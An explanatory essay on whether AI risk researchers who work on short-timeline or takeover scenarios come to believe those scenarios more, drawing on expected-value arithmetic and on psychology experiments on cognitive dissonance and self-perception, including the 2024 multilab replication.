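# How acting on an AI scenario could lead researchers to believe it

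## Acting on an AI scenario and believing it

People who work on the risks of artificial intelligence have to decide which future to prepare for. Some prepare for short timelines, in which AI able to transform the world, or to automate AI research, arrives within a few years. Some prepare for a takeover scenario, in which AI systems seize control from humans. Acting on a scenario means choosing work or plans that would be useful if the scenario came true. A person can do this without thinking the scenario likely. Their credence in it, meaning the probability they give it, might be 15%, for example.

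Since the 1950s, psychologists have reported experiments in which people changed their beliefs to fit what they had done. If AI researchers do the same, part of their confidence in a scenario may come from the years they have spent working on it. Funders and governments rely on these researchers' forecasts, so even a modest effect would affect decisions outside the field.

### Why someone might work on an unlikely scenario

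Take a researcher who gives 15% to AI automating AI research by the end of 2028, a low figure beside that of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, who expect AI able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. She is considering a project that would do 4 units of good if automation comes by that date and 0.5 units otherwise. The units are arbitrary; only their ratio matters. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives

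0.15 × 4 = 0.60 from the world where automation comes by the end of 2028, and

0.85 × 0.5 = 0.43 from the world where it does not.

The project is worth about 1.03 units in expectation, and nearly three fifths of that comes from a world she thinks will probably not happen. If her other option is worth 0.8 units in either world, she should take the 2028 project, as she should at any credence above about 9%, where the two options tie. This calculation gives her no reason to raise her credence above 15%. She would make the same choice at 10% or 60%, so a colleague who knows only which project she chose learns very little about her forecast.

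The sum depends on the 4 being much larger than the 0.5. A post on the blog Multiplier gives two reasons to expect such a gap. If AI arrives soon, few other people will have had time to work on the problem, so each person's contribution counts for more. Researchers can also aim their work better, because they probably already know the companies, techniques and political leaders involved. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) disputes the premise, arguing that longer timelines leave more years to build up money, researchers and understanding. For reducing the risk of takeover, it favours the shorter end of a two-to-ten-year range for direct work and the longer end for funding.

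The Multiplier post also makes a calculation much like the researcher's. It starts from estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, of when people will make the decisions that matter most for how AI turns out: 15% of that importance falls before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. The post then multiplies the share before 2029 by three, because a person's work would have more influence then, and divides the share after 2036 by three. Rescaled to add up to 100%, the shares become about 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. This weighting changes a student's better option from spending 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy to starting work at once. The multipliers are crudely adapted from answers to a somewhat different survey question, and the post says they may be totally wrong.

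In that calculation, the 15% is a share of importance, and the 44% is the same share after an adjustment for influence. Neither is a probability that AI research will be automated. Someone who plans around the 44% every day could still start giving a similar number when asked for a forecast, and nothing in the arithmetic would reveal the mistake.

Some people in the field plan for scenarios without claiming to be sure of them. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, another AI safety organisation, called it "plausible" that AI could replace a top researcher at a leading AI company by 2027, and asked for detailed plans on that basis. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022) borrows a strategy from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind works out which draws could still win the game and plays as if one of them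 will come. According to the post, good players do this without deceiving themselves about the odds.

One commenter on that post doubted that people can so neatly separate acting on a scenario from believing it. Summarising an argument by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, the commenter wrote that people facing bad odds assume they are in a world where their plan might work, and that after doing this a couple of times "you're just living in a fantasy world". The commenter admitted to some confusion about the point, and was worried about hopeful assumptions about survival, not short timelines. Still, the comment shows that someone in the field worries that a planning assumption can become a belief.

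### Belief drift and how to measure it

Belief drift is a rise in credence caused by acting on a scenario rather than by evidence about it. It still counts as drift if the higher credence turns out to be more accurate. For example, if acting on a scenario in which AI automates AI research in 2028 raises a researcher's credence in it, and the scenario then happens, drift will have improved her forecast.

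Tracking one researcher's credence over time cannot reveal drift, because news also changes what she believes. In November 2026, for example, a report by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, led many people to shorten their timelines at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of these changes and thought many people should have made them months earlier, but worried that some were overreacting. A researcher whose credence jumped that month may have been responding to the report, to her job or to both.

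The remedy is a comparison group. Imagine a large number of people who all give 15% to automation by the end of 2028. A coin toss sends half of them to work on that scenario and half to other work, and everyone follows the same news. Two years later the people working on the scenario average 22% and the others average 19%. The news accounts for the 4 points that both groups gained. The remaining 3 points are the drift:

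(22 − 15) − (19 − 15) = 3.

This calculation isolates what the work added. It can't be used to judge whether 19% was the right response to the news, because both groups may have reacted too much or too little.

In ordinary life, where nobody assigns work by coin toss, two innocent explanations can produce the same pattern. One is selection, in which people who already believe a scenario choose to work on it. Selection alone may explain a survey that finds higher credences among short-timeline researchers than among other forecasters. The coin toss removes selection because believers and doubters are equally likely to be assigned to each kind of work.

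The other innocent explanation is that researchers learn from the work, and the coin toss does not rule this out. In early 2026 Greenblatt raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%, as he explained in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" stands for software engineering). Part of his reason was public evidence that several new models had performed better than he expected, and part was the results of tests he had run himself. He had AI systems work with little help on two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 person-years, and they completed what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work. Someone in another job would not have run those tests, but the results are still evidence about the scenario, so a rise in belief based on them is not drift.

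To separate drift from learning, an experimenter would have to give the comparison group everything that the other group found out on the job. Even then, some cases would be hard to classify. A researcher who works on short timelines hears mostly from colleagues who expect them, and what she hears may be true. She has learned something if she allows for the one-sidedness of her sources, but any extra change in her beliefs from forgetting to do so is drift. Greenblatt did record evidence on the other side, chiefly that AI systems still showed poor judgement in many domains. His Redwood Research post also shows how noisy one person's forecasts are. He described his guesses as unstable and reported moving a moderate amount towards longer timelines within a single week, just from thinking more. Swings like that would hide a drift of 3 points, so a study has to average over many people to detect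 it.

### Four mechanisms and a rival

Psychologists have proposed several ways in which acting could change belief, and four of them could apply to the researcher with the 15% credence.

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding inconsistent thoughts. People supposedly relieve it by changing one of those thoughts. A researcher who doubts that automation is near but spends every working day preparing for it could relieve the discomfort by doubting less.

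Self-perception means inferring one's beliefs from one's own behavior. A researcher who turned down other jobs for this one might calmly conclude that they must take the 2028 scenario seriously.

Effort justification is valuing something more because one has worked or suffered for it. After years of long hours, the researcher might value her project at 6 units in the 2028 world instead of 4, while still giving that world a 15% probability.

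Sunk commitment combines two ideas. A sunk cost is money, time or reputation that someone has spent and cannot recover, and escalation of commitment is putting more into a failing course of action because of what one has already put in. The researcher might stay with her project because she had built a team and a public name around it, even after her credence had fallen to 5%, which is too low for the calculation to favour continuing.

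The rival explanation is self-persuasion, in which people come to believe a position by arguing for it. A researcher who writes grant applications and gives talks about short timelines has to explain why 2028 is a realistic date, and she may convince herself by doing so.

The table gives the usual version of each account. "Prior doubt" means that the person must start out disbelieving what their behaviour implies.

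| Mechanism | Needs discomfort? | Needs free choice? | Needs effort? | Needs prior doubt? | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive dissonance | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Changed probability |
| Self-perception | No | Yes | No | No, but the earlier view must be weak or vague | Changed probability |
| Effort justification | Yes, in the usual account | Yes | Yes | No | Changed valuation |
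| Sunk commitment | No | Not strictly, though responsibility for the first decision strengthens it | No; any past outlay will do | No | Continued investment |
| Self-persuasion | No | No | Only the work of producing arguments | No | Changed probability |

Belief drift occurs only when a researcher changes the probability she assigns to the scenario. Effort justification changes the value she places on her work (the 4 in her sum), and sunk commitment can keep her working on the project without changing any number in the sum. Either could lead to drift indirectly if she defended her project by arguing that the scenario is more likely. But an experiment that finds people valuing their work more or refusing to quit doesn't show that their forecasts changed.

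The expected-value sum should also protect her more against some of these mechanisms than others. Dissonance requires two conflicting thoughts, and "I give this 15%" does not conflict with "I work on this" for someone who has the sum in mind. Self-perception should weaken too, because the sum explains her behaviour without strong belief. The sum does not protect her against self-persuasion, because a person can know exactly why she is arguing for a position and still find the arguments good. Self-persuasion is also the hardest of the five to distinguish from learning, since some of the arguments she produces may be sound and new to her.

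The coin-toss experiment could miss drift that depends on people having freely chosen to work on a scenario, because people who are ordered to do it have an obvious excuse for their behaviour. Psychologists usually avoid this problem by using the coin toss to decide who receives a request, then letting those people decide whether to agree. The comparison has to include everyone who received the request, because dropping those who refused would reintroduce selection bias.

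### How to read the experiments

Psychologists measure attitudes on many different scales, so they often report results as an effect size, written d. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around their average. If the credences in the imagined experiment have a standard deviation of 12 points, a drift of 3 points gives d = 3/12 = 0.25. If the credences also follow a bell curve, the average person working on the scenario would have a higher credence than about 60% of the comparison group. An experimenter who compared the two groups once, at the end, would need roughly 250 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, and few specialisms within AI safety could supply that many.

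Converting an effect size back into percentage points requires guessing how much AI researchers' forecasts vary. Suppose an experiment on students' opinions of a campus policy found d = 0.25. The same effect on researchers' forecasts would equal 3 points of credence if those forecasts had a standard deviation of 12 points, and 5 points if it were 20. Forecasts also may not shift as easily as opinions do.

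In a preregistered study, researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses and analysis before they collect the data. This helps prevent them from choosing the analysis after seeing the results. Suppose a team measures five unrelated outcomes, none of which the treatment affects, and tests each at the usual threshold, which gives a false positive one time in twenty. The chance of at least one false positive is about 23%. If the paper reports only that outcome, readers can't know about the other four. Many of the classic experiments on behaviour and belief are older than preregistration, so it is important whether later teams have repeated them and got the same result.

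The same four questions therefore apply to each experiment or field case. Who took part? Students with no fixed view on a subject may change their minds more easily than specialists who have published forecasts on it. What did the experimenters assign at random, if anything? If people chose their own course, selection could explain the result. What did the experimenters measure, and how long afterwards? Rating how interesting a task was within an hour of doing it is quite different from stating a probability after three years in a research job. Did the result replicate, preferably in a large preregistered study by independent researchers?

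## Students who argued against their own view: tests of cognitive dissonance

The American psychologist Leon Festinger published his theory of cognitive dissonance in 1957. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, a later article for general readers, Festinger (1962) compared dissonance to hunger. Just as hunger drives people to eat, dissonance drives them to change what they think or do, although finding food is usually easier than resolving an inconsistency.

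Two things a person knows are dissonant if someone who knew one of them would not expect the other. Festinger's example was a man who stands in the rain and notices that he is not getting wet. People expect different things, so the same facts can be dissonant for one person and not for another. Failure surprises a very self-confident person, for example, but someone with a low opinion of himself may have expected it.

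In the experiments in this section, people say something they do not privately believe. They somewhat resemble the researcher with the 15% credence, who spends her days talking and planning as if the 2028 scenario will happen.

### Why a small reward should change minds more

Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, worked through such a case in four steps.

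1. A person who believes one thing and has publicly said the opposite knows two things that do not fit together.
2. She also knows why she said it. Promises, threats and good reasons all fit with having made the statement. Festinger called such knowledge consonant.
3. The total dissonance depends on the balance. If D stands for everything that conflicts with the statement and C for everything that fits with it, the dissonance is a function of D / (D + C).
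4. She can reduce the dissonance by changing her private belief to match what she said. The greater the dissonance, the stronger the pressure to do this.

Suppose the conflict has a weight of 4. If the reason for speaking is weak, with a weight of 1, the ratio is 4/(4+1), or 0.8. If the reason is strong, with a weight of 12, the ratio falls to 4/(4+12), or 0.25. The weights are invented, and the formula is useful only for showing that more justification means less dissonance.

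A reward should therefore change a person's mind most when it is just large enough to make her say something she doesn't believe. With a larger reward, she can explain her statement by the money and keep her original belief. This is the opposite of the common-sense view that people who are paid more to say something will come to believe it more.

The prediction also assumes that she has no easier way to remove the dissonance than changing her mind. Retracting her statement would remove it, so Festinger limited the argument to statements that people cannot take back. He reported a related result by Jon Jecker, in which high school girls justified a choice only once they knew it meant giving up the alternative. Jecker asked the girls to choose one of two records as a gift. Girls who received only the record they chose then rated it higher, relative to the other, than they had before. Girls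 who received both records, or who did not yet know whether they would, showed no systematic change.

### One dollar or twenty

Festinger and Carlsmith tested the theory on 71 male students at Stanford University. Each student spent half an hour filling a tray with spools and emptying it, then another half hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then pretended that the session was over. He told some students that his usual assistant was away, and offered to hire them to tell the next participant, actually a student who worked for the experimenters, that the tasks were interesting and fun. He offered one group 1 dollar and another 20 dollars. A control group did the same tasks but did not have to praise them.

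Afterwards an interviewer who did not know the students' groups asked each student to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely interesting). With 20 students in each group, the average rating was −0.45 in the control group, +1.35 in the 1-dollar group and −0.05 in the 20-dollar group. The gap between the two paid groups was about 0.7 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3 times in 100.

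Festinger and Carlsmith tested whether the students in the 1-dollar group had convinced themselves by working harder at the lie. They secretly recorded the conversations and had two people rate them for content, persuasiveness and time spent on the subject. The 20-dollar group scored slightly higher on every rating, so extra effort by the 1-dollar group could not explain the result.

The researchers reported discarding the data of 11 students, seven from the 1-dollar group and four from the 20-dollar group, which weakens the experiment. Some of the 11 had become suspicious, but three had refused the job and two had told the woman that the tasks were really boring. Dropping people who refuse brings back selection bias, which could have made the effect look larger than it was because the control group lost nobody.

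Another interview question, also relevant to AI researchers, asked how scientifically valuable the experiment was. Festinger and Carlsmith had told both hired groups that the experiment needed their help, which gave them a reason besides money. They suspected that students might reduce dissonance by exaggerating that reason. The 1-dollar group rated the experiment's value higher than the 20-dollar group did, though chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8 times in 100. If the difference was real, people who lack a good justification for what they did can exaggerate the justification they have instead of changing their original belief.

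Arthur Cohen of New York University later paid students 50 cents, $1, $5 or $10 to write essays against their own opinions. According to Festinger, the students who received the least changed their opinions the most.

### From payment to free choice

Varying how much people are paid to make a statement can also change who agrees to make it. In a 1953 experiment by Herbert Kelman, more people agreed when the reward was larger, so the groups who complied were no longer comparable. Psychologists also proposed other explanations for the payment results. According to *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024), later researchers therefore varied how much choice participants had instead.

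In this version, known as induced compliance, every student writes an essay against their own view. The experimenter reminds one group that they are free to refuse and tells the other group to start. Like the 20 dollars, an instruction gives students an outside reason for what they did, so those who agreed freely should change their attitudes more.

Over the following decades, researchers came to regard free choice as necessary for attitude change, according to *Cognitive Dissonance*, a textbook chapter by Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues. Some added that people must also feel responsible for a harmful consequence of their actions. In 1996 Harmon-Jones and colleagues reported attitude change without harmful consequences, but most researchers continued to treat choice as essential.

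In a typical experiment, published in 1983, Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper recruited 30 students who opposed a ban on alcohol on campus. Ten wrote in favour of the ban after being reminded that they were free to refuse, ten were told to write in favour of it, and ten freely wrote against it. The students who had freely argued for the ban moved furthest towards supporting it. The effect size was 2.40, which is implausibly large. Two meta-analyses, which pool many studies, found average effects of 0.81 and 0.51 for this kind of experiment.

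### The 2024 replication

Vaidis and colleagues based a much larger experiment on Croyle and Cooper's. Thirty-nine laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students. Reviewers approved the design and the main analyses before data collection began.

In nearly all the laboratories, students read that their university was considering a large increase in tuition fees. A committee supposedly had enough arguments against the increase and wanted arguments in favour to help it make a recommendation. The researchers divided the students at random into three groups. The experimenter reminded the first group that they could refuse, and they signed a form saying they would get their payment or course credit either way. They then wrote arguments for the increase. The experimenter simply told the second group to begin writing the same kind of essay. The third group freely wrote about other topics that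 future committees should look into, which didn't require them to contradict their own opinions. Everyone had up to five minutes to write.

Immediately afterwards, the students rated their agreement with a fee increase from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). Most had answered the same question at least a week earlier.

The main analysis covered 3,822 students. Vaidis and colleagues left out those who guessed the purpose of the study, those who would not be at the same university the next year, those whose session was disturbed, and everyone from one laboratory where too many people dropped out. Unlike Festinger and Carlsmith, they kept students who refused to write the essay or who argued for the wrong side. An analysis without those students gave much the same results.

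| Group | Felt free to decline (1–9) | Agreement after the essay (1–9) | Average change in agreement | Felt conflicted (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, free choice | 6.50 | 2.60 | 1.00 | 2.61 |
| Argued for the policy, on instruction | 4.44 | 2.66 | 0.97 | 2.66 |
| Neutral essay, free choice | 6.91 | 2.14 | 0.47 | 1.89 |

The column for change includes only the students who gave a rating before the essay, about 2,700 in all.

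Students who freely chose to argue for the policy did not agree with it detectably more than students who were told to argue for it (d = −0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04). The interval allows only a tiny effect in the direction that dissonance researchers expected. This result is informative because the team had planned a sample large enough to give a 95% chance of positive results in all four main comparisons, even if the effect of choice was as small as 0.20.

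Arguing for the policy did make a difference. Students who freely did so ended up more favourable than students who wrote the neutral essay (d = 0.26, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.34), and the effects did not vary significantly between laboratories. But the neutral group also moved, by 0.47 points. Their average had started at 1.62, close to the bottom of the scale, where ratings have more room to rise than to fall. As in the imagined coin-toss experiment on researchers, the comparison group's movement has to come off the total:

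1.00 − 0.47 = 0.53.

So the essay itself accounts for about half a point on a nine-point scale. The average student who had argued for higher fees still firmly opposed them.

The reason the essay had this effect is less clear. Unlike the neutral group, the students who argued for the policy had contradicted their own view and had also spent several minutes thinking of reasons for a fee increase. Dissonance could explain the change, but the students may instead have found some of their reasons convincing (self-persuasion) or inferred their attitude from what they had written (self-perception).

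### Conflict without the expected consequence

Students who argued for the policy also reported feeling more uncomfortable while writing than the neutral group (d = 0.22) and considerably more conflicted (d = 0.58). This is roughly what Festinger would have expected, and it counts against self-perception theory, which does not involve discomfort.

But dissonance can explain the attitude change only if the conflict caused it. Vaidis and colleagues tested this with a mediation analysis. Students who freely argued for the policy were 0.46 points more favourable to it than the neutral group. If conflict produced that gap, the gap should be smaller between students who felt equally conflicted. Instead it grew to 0.63 points. When the researchers compared students who felt equal discomfort, it grew to 0.51.

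It grew because the students who felt most conflicted were the least favourable to the policy. Among those who freely argued for it, each extra point on the five-point conflict scale was associated with 0.32 points less agreement. Students who hated the idea of higher fees may have felt the most torn and also been the hardest to persuade. Alternatively, students who changed their minds may have relieved their conflict by doing so, and then remembered less of it when asked a few minutes later. The second explanation is compatible with dissonance theory, but Vaidis and colleagues warned against firm conclusions because they had not designed the study to test the role of feelings. The essay clearly produced both conflict and a small change of attitude, but there is no evidence that one led to the other.

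### The critics and the reply

Several psychologists published criticisms later in 2024. Ten members of the replication team answered them in *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024).

Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones pointed out that the students instructed to write still felt fairly free. Their average rating of 4.44 was near the middle of the scale and higher than in most earlier studies. If they felt free enough to experience dissonance, both groups would have changed their attitudes for the same reason, and comparing them would be uninformative. Sleegers and colleagues accepted that the rating was high, but found nine earlier studies with higher ratings, whose researchers had all interpreted their results as support for the theory. Sleegers and colleagues added that researchers have never agreed on how much freedom is too much for students in this group.

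Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, reanalysed the data by how free each student reported feeling rather than by which instructions the student had received. Students who argued for the policy moved towards it only if they reported feeling very free. Sleegers and colleagues objected that nobody had assigned these feelings at random. A student who strongly objected to higher fees might feel less free while writing in favour of them and also be less willing to change her mind. In the neutral group, students who felt freer moved less, which dissonance does not explain.

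The original comparison also gives reason to doubt the theory. The experimenters' reminder made students feel freer, by about two points on the nine-point scale. If attitude change increased steadily with how free students felt, the reminded group should have changed more, but it did not. The theory could still hold if students only need to feel free enough, and most already did at 4.44, but showing this would require a new experiment with a group who felt much less free.

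The critics also suggested that the pandemic, nervous experimenters, long essays or the short unrelated task at the start might have weakened the effect. Sleegers and colleagues replied that a distraction such as the pandemic should also have removed the difference between the policy essays and the neutral ones. People in ordinary life have almost always just been doing something else, so if a few minutes of an unrelated task can remove the effect of choice, that effect is unlikely to matter much outside the laboratory.

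The reply also included a survey of 104 earlier experiments of this type. They averaged about 17 people per group, and none was preregistered. An experiment with groups that small would have only about a one-in-ten chance of detecting an effect of 0.26. A difference would have to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so any experiment that did detect the effect would overestimate it. If journals mostly published the successes, dozens of small studies could give consistent results that exaggerate the effect several times over. One large null result is therefore more persuasive than it would be if the earlier evidence were strong.

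The argument continued after 2024. In 2025, Eddie Harmon-Jones and colleagues published *Valid replications require valid methods*, and the blog Replication Index replied with a post that repeated the title and added "And Originals Don't?" Another team registered a plan to reanalyse the data from the 3,822 students by culture. In *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance*, they predict stronger effects in more individualistic countries and among people who see themselves as more independent of others. Such a pattern could mean that the worldwide average conceals an effect of choice in some places, but a large hidden effect is unlikely because the results were similar across laboratories.

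These results don't refute the theory as a whole, and the replication team didn't claim they did. In their chapter, Buttlar, Vaidis and colleagues recommend other ways of producing dissonance. One uses the discomfort of people who care about animals but eat them, and a registered replication has supported work in that area. But the experiments on arguing against one's own view are no longer good evidence that people change their beliefs more when they choose what to do than when they are told to do it.

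### What the researcher with the 15% credence has to justify

The students said things they disagreed with, but the researcher can work on a scenario she doubts without contradicting herself, because her expected-value calculation can justify the work even if the scenario is unlikely. Under Festinger's definition, her work is dissonant with her forecast only if we would expect someone who gave the scenario a 15% chance to work on something else.

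She may still feel some tension, for example when friends ask why she is preparing for something she thinks will probably not happen. The sum should help her as the 20 dollars helped the Stanford students. It is a good reason for her behaviour that does not depend on the scenario being likely, so it adds to C in Festinger's ratio and leaves her less to resolve. Festinger counted reasons, as well as rewards and threats, among the things that justify an action. On this account, a researcher with a clear argument for acting on a 15% chance should drift less towards believing the scenario than a colleague who took the same job because of a vague feeling that it was important.

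The protection depends on how strong the argument is. In the earlier example, the 2028 project was worth 1.03 units at a credence of 15%, against 0.80 for her other option. At 10% it would be worth 0.85, making her justification barely sufficient, which is where Festinger expected the most change. At 5% it would be worth 0.68, and continuing would contradict her own calculation. She would then be in real dissonance, which she could end by leaving, raising her credence, or deciding that the project would do more good than she had thought. The Stanford students' ratings of scientific value are some evidence that people sometimes do the last of these, which would leave her forecast unchanged. Merely having a reason is not enough either, since the 1-dollar group knew that the experiment needed their help and came to like the tasks anyway.

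However, she chose her job freely, and if she gave up a higher salary for it, she can't explain her choice by the money. Before 2024 this would have been a strong argument for expecting her beliefs to drift, but it is now a weak one. If researchers' credences have a standard deviation of 12 points, as in the earlier example, the top of the replication's interval for the effect of free choice (0.04 standard deviations) would be a shift of about half a percentage point. But agreeing to write for five minutes is a much smaller choice than choosing a career, so the replication can't rule out an effect of the larger choice.

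Public commitment is a more serious concern. A researcher who tells an audience "I give this 15%, and it is worth preparing for" has said what she believes. But she may leave out the probability in a talk or a grant application, or when a journalist wants a date. If she says publicly that AI will automate AI research by 2028, she has contradicted her private forecast much as the students contradicted their own views, and a statement in print is hard to take back. The case usually cited for the power of public commitment is a flying-saucer group whose prophecy failed, but Kelly (2025) argues that the original account misled its readers. Unlike the Stanford students, forecasters can also publish a revised number. Where colleagues treat revisions as normal, she can correct an exaggeration instead of coming to believe it.

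Her work can also have consequences for other people. A student might skip a master's degree because of what she said about 2028, or a funder might move money away from projects that need ten years. If automation then takes much longer, she will have helped to cause the loss. Psychologists who emphasise responsibility for harm would expect this to put more pressure on her beliefs than a dull task or a campus essay would. The replication is of limited help in judging how much more. Its students had some reason to feel responsible, because they believed a committee would use their arguments when deciding on fees they might have to pay. But all three groups wrote for the committee, and the experimenters did not vary the stakes.

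The experiments therefore match her job most closely when she argues for more than she believes. If the essay effect of 0.26 carried over to forecasts with a standard deviation of 12 points, it would add about 3 points to her 15%. That is a guess, because the students gave opinions on a policy, which events can't prove right or wrong, while she gives a probability that colleagues can challenge and that can be checked against events in 2028. The students also gave their opinions within minutes of finishing the essay. A single rating after a single essay can't show whether the change would fade by the next morning, in which case it wouldn't matter to a forecaster, or grow with each new talk, in which case it would matter a great deal.

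## People who infer their beliefs from their behaviour: self-perception

In the experiment by Vaidis and colleagues, the students who argued for higher fees ended up slightly less opposed to them. Dissonance may explain this, but in the 1960s the American psychologist Daryl Bem offered another explanation, which doesn't require discomfort.

According to Bem's self-perception theory, people partly infer their attitudes from what they see themselves do and the circumstances in which they do it. A woman asked whether her husband likes brown bread may reply that he must, since he is always eating it. Bem thought the husband might work out his own answer in the same way. People rely on such inferences most when their inner cues, such as feelings or remembered opinions, are "weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable" (Bem and McConnell, 1970, quoted in Greenwald, 1975).

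The better an outside reason explains an action, the less the action reveals about the person. Psychologists call this discounting. A man who eats brown bread because there is no other bread in the house learns little about his tastes. Bem therefore predicted, as Festinger did, that people who act freely or for little money will change their attitudes more, which made the two theories very hard to tell apart.

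### Observers who guessed the students' ratings

In 1967 Bem published a simulation of the experiment in which Festinger and Carlsmith paid students $1 or $20 to praise dull tasks. He played 75 undergraduates a recorded description of the tasks that one student had done. A third heard nothing more, a third also heard that he had accepted $1 to tell the next participant that the tasks were fun, and a third heard that he had accepted $20. All of them then guessed how he would rate the tasks on the original scale, from −5 to +5.

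| Group | Students' own average rating | Observers' average guess |
|---|---|---|
| No request to praise the tasks | −0.45 | −1.56 |
| Paid 1 dollar | +1.35 | +0.52 |
| Paid 20 dollars | −0.05 | −1.96 |

The observers' guesses were all too low, but they correctly expected the 1-dollar student to like the tasks most. They had told no lie and had no dissonance to reduce. They could have reached this conclusion by discounting the praise of someone paid 20 dollars, who was probably doing it for the money, and reasoning that someone paid only 1 dollar may partly mean it.

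The simulation showed that people can predict the result without the idea of dissonance, but it could not show how the students had arrived at their ratings. Someone who feels no grief can correctly predict that a friend will cry at a funeral, even though grief is what makes the friend cry.

The guesses also depended on what observers knew and noticed. In 1968 Russell Jones and colleagues gave observers more information about participants' original opinions, and the guesses no longer matched the real results. Wegner and Finstuen (1977) found that observers who concentrated on the person attributed his behaviour to inner motives, while those who concentrated on his situation attributed it to outside incentives.

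Bem responded to the first problem by arguing that real participants do not have their original opinions in mind either. He and McConnell asked people whose attitudes had just shifted to recall their earlier attitudes. As Wood (1982) notes in *Retrieval of Attitude-Relevant Information From Memory*, people tended to remember their old attitudes as similar to their new ones.

This suggested a way to test the theories against each other, which was to remind people of their original view. Dissonance theory predicts that the reminder will make them change their view more, because the conflict becomes more vivid, whereas self-perception theory predicts that they will change it less, because they now have a strong inner cue. Greenwald considered such tests inconclusive. One difficulty is that a reminder may also make people hold their original view more firmly, which a dissonance theorist can count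 as another way of removing the conflict.

### Behaviour close to one's view and far from it

In *Dissonance and self-perception*, Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1977) proposed that each theory was right about a different kind of behaviour. They distinguished the positions a person finds acceptable, her latitude of acceptance, from those she objects to, her latitude of rejection. The researcher whose best guess is 15% might accept anything from 10% to 25% and reject 60%. According to the paper, endorsing a position she accepts leads to self-perception, and endorsing one she rejects leads to dissonance.

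Their experiment relied on the fact that only dissonance involves discomfort. Zanna and Cooper had reported in 1974 that people who could blame their discomfort on something else did not change their attitudes. Giving people something else to blame should therefore prevent attitude change through dissonance but not through self-perception.

Half the participants committed to endorsing a position they found acceptable, and half to endorsing one they rejected. Within each half, one group had little choice, another chose freely, and a third chose freely but could attribute any tension to something in their surroundings. Compared with the low-choice group, the third group showed attitude change when they endorsed an acceptable position, but not when they endorsed one they rejected.

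The results fit the proposal well, but the experiment had only 48 participants, eight in each of six conditions, according to Sleegers and colleagues' survey of earlier studies. With groups this small, two averages must differ by about a full standard deviation to be statistically significant. Half of the argument also depends on finding no change in one group, and the experiment could easily have missed a real change there.

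David Ronis and Anthony Greenwald questioned the proposal in 1979. Fazio, Zanna and Cooper replied in *On the relationship of data to theory* (1979) that neither theory alone could explain all the existing results. They may be right, but many of those results came from experiments nearly as small as their own.

The 2024 replication mostly tested the kind of case that dissonance theory is meant to explain, because the students began strongly opposed to higher fees. They reported feeling conflict, which counts against explaining the result by self-perception alone. The study found no effect of free choice, which is a problem for both theories. By Bem's reasoning, too, students who were told to write their essays should have inferred less about their own beliefs from them. We learn little from either result about people who act on a view close to their own, as the researcher does.

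### Clear attitudes and hazy ones

If Bem was right that people infer their attitudes from their behaviour when inner cues are weak, those with poorly formed attitudes should be the easiest to influence. Shelly Chaiken and Mark Baldwin tested this in 1981. They first measured how well people's feelings about being an environmentalist agreed with their beliefs about it, and took close agreement as a sign of a well-formed attitude. They then worded a questionnaire to make people notice different parts of their past. It's easier to say yes when asked if you do something green "occasionally" than "frequently", so people with similar habits could come away with different impressions of themselves. Afterwards, people with poorly formed attitudes described themselves as more or less environmentalist depending on the wording they had seen, while those with well-formed attitudes did not.

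This method changes only how people see their behaviour, not the behaviour itself. People learn nothing about the environment by ticking boxes, so learning can't explain the result. Selection can't explain it either, because the experimenter assigns the wording at random.

Wood instead measured attitude strength by giving students two minutes to list what they believed about preserving the environment, and also having them list things they had done about it. A week or two later, Wood asked some of them to present arguments for preservation to two people on campus. Half of these students were offered 5 dollars, which lay in front of them for the rest of the session. Among students who had listed little, those offered money attributed their agreement less to their own beliefs, and ended up less favourable to preservation, than those offered nothing. Students who had listed more mostly said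 they had agreed because they believed in preservation, whether or not they were offered money, and their support for it did not drop.

Wood did not assign knowledge at random, and students who could list more may have differed in other ways, such as caring more about the issue. In the experiment, payment weakened an attitude, which is different from unpaid work strengthening one. In a companion experiment, students who could list little were more easily persuaded by someone else's arguments against preservation. People with vague views can be influenced in several ways, so evidence that their beliefs change more would not by itself show that self-perception was the cause.

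In a Dutch experiment reported in *On the nature of attitude–behavior relations*, Holland, Verplanken and Van Knippenberg (2002) measured people's attitudes to Greenpeace, asked them a week later for a real donation, and immediately measured their attitudes again. Strong attitudes predicted who would give, while weak ones tended to shift afterwards to match what the person had done. But people chose whether to donate, so some may have given because they had already warmed to Greenpeace during the week.

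Lacasse (2016), in *Don't be satisfied, identify!*, used a manipulation like Chaiken and Baldwin's on 114 American adults and also measured their attitudes to climate change. People led to notice many of their own green habits saw themselves as about 0.4 standard deviations more environmentally friendly. They were not detectably more concerned about climate change or more supportive of green policies. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect, since its chance of detecting a difference reached 80% only for differences of at least 0.54 standard deviations.

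Lacasse also found that people felt less guilty after noticing their own green habits, and people who felt less guilty were less concerned about the climate. This may have cancelled some of the effect of seeing themselves as green. In a second experiment, Lacasse told people who had reported many green habits that they were "environmentalists". The label strengthened their green identity without reducing their guilt, and the overall effect on their attitudes was more positive.

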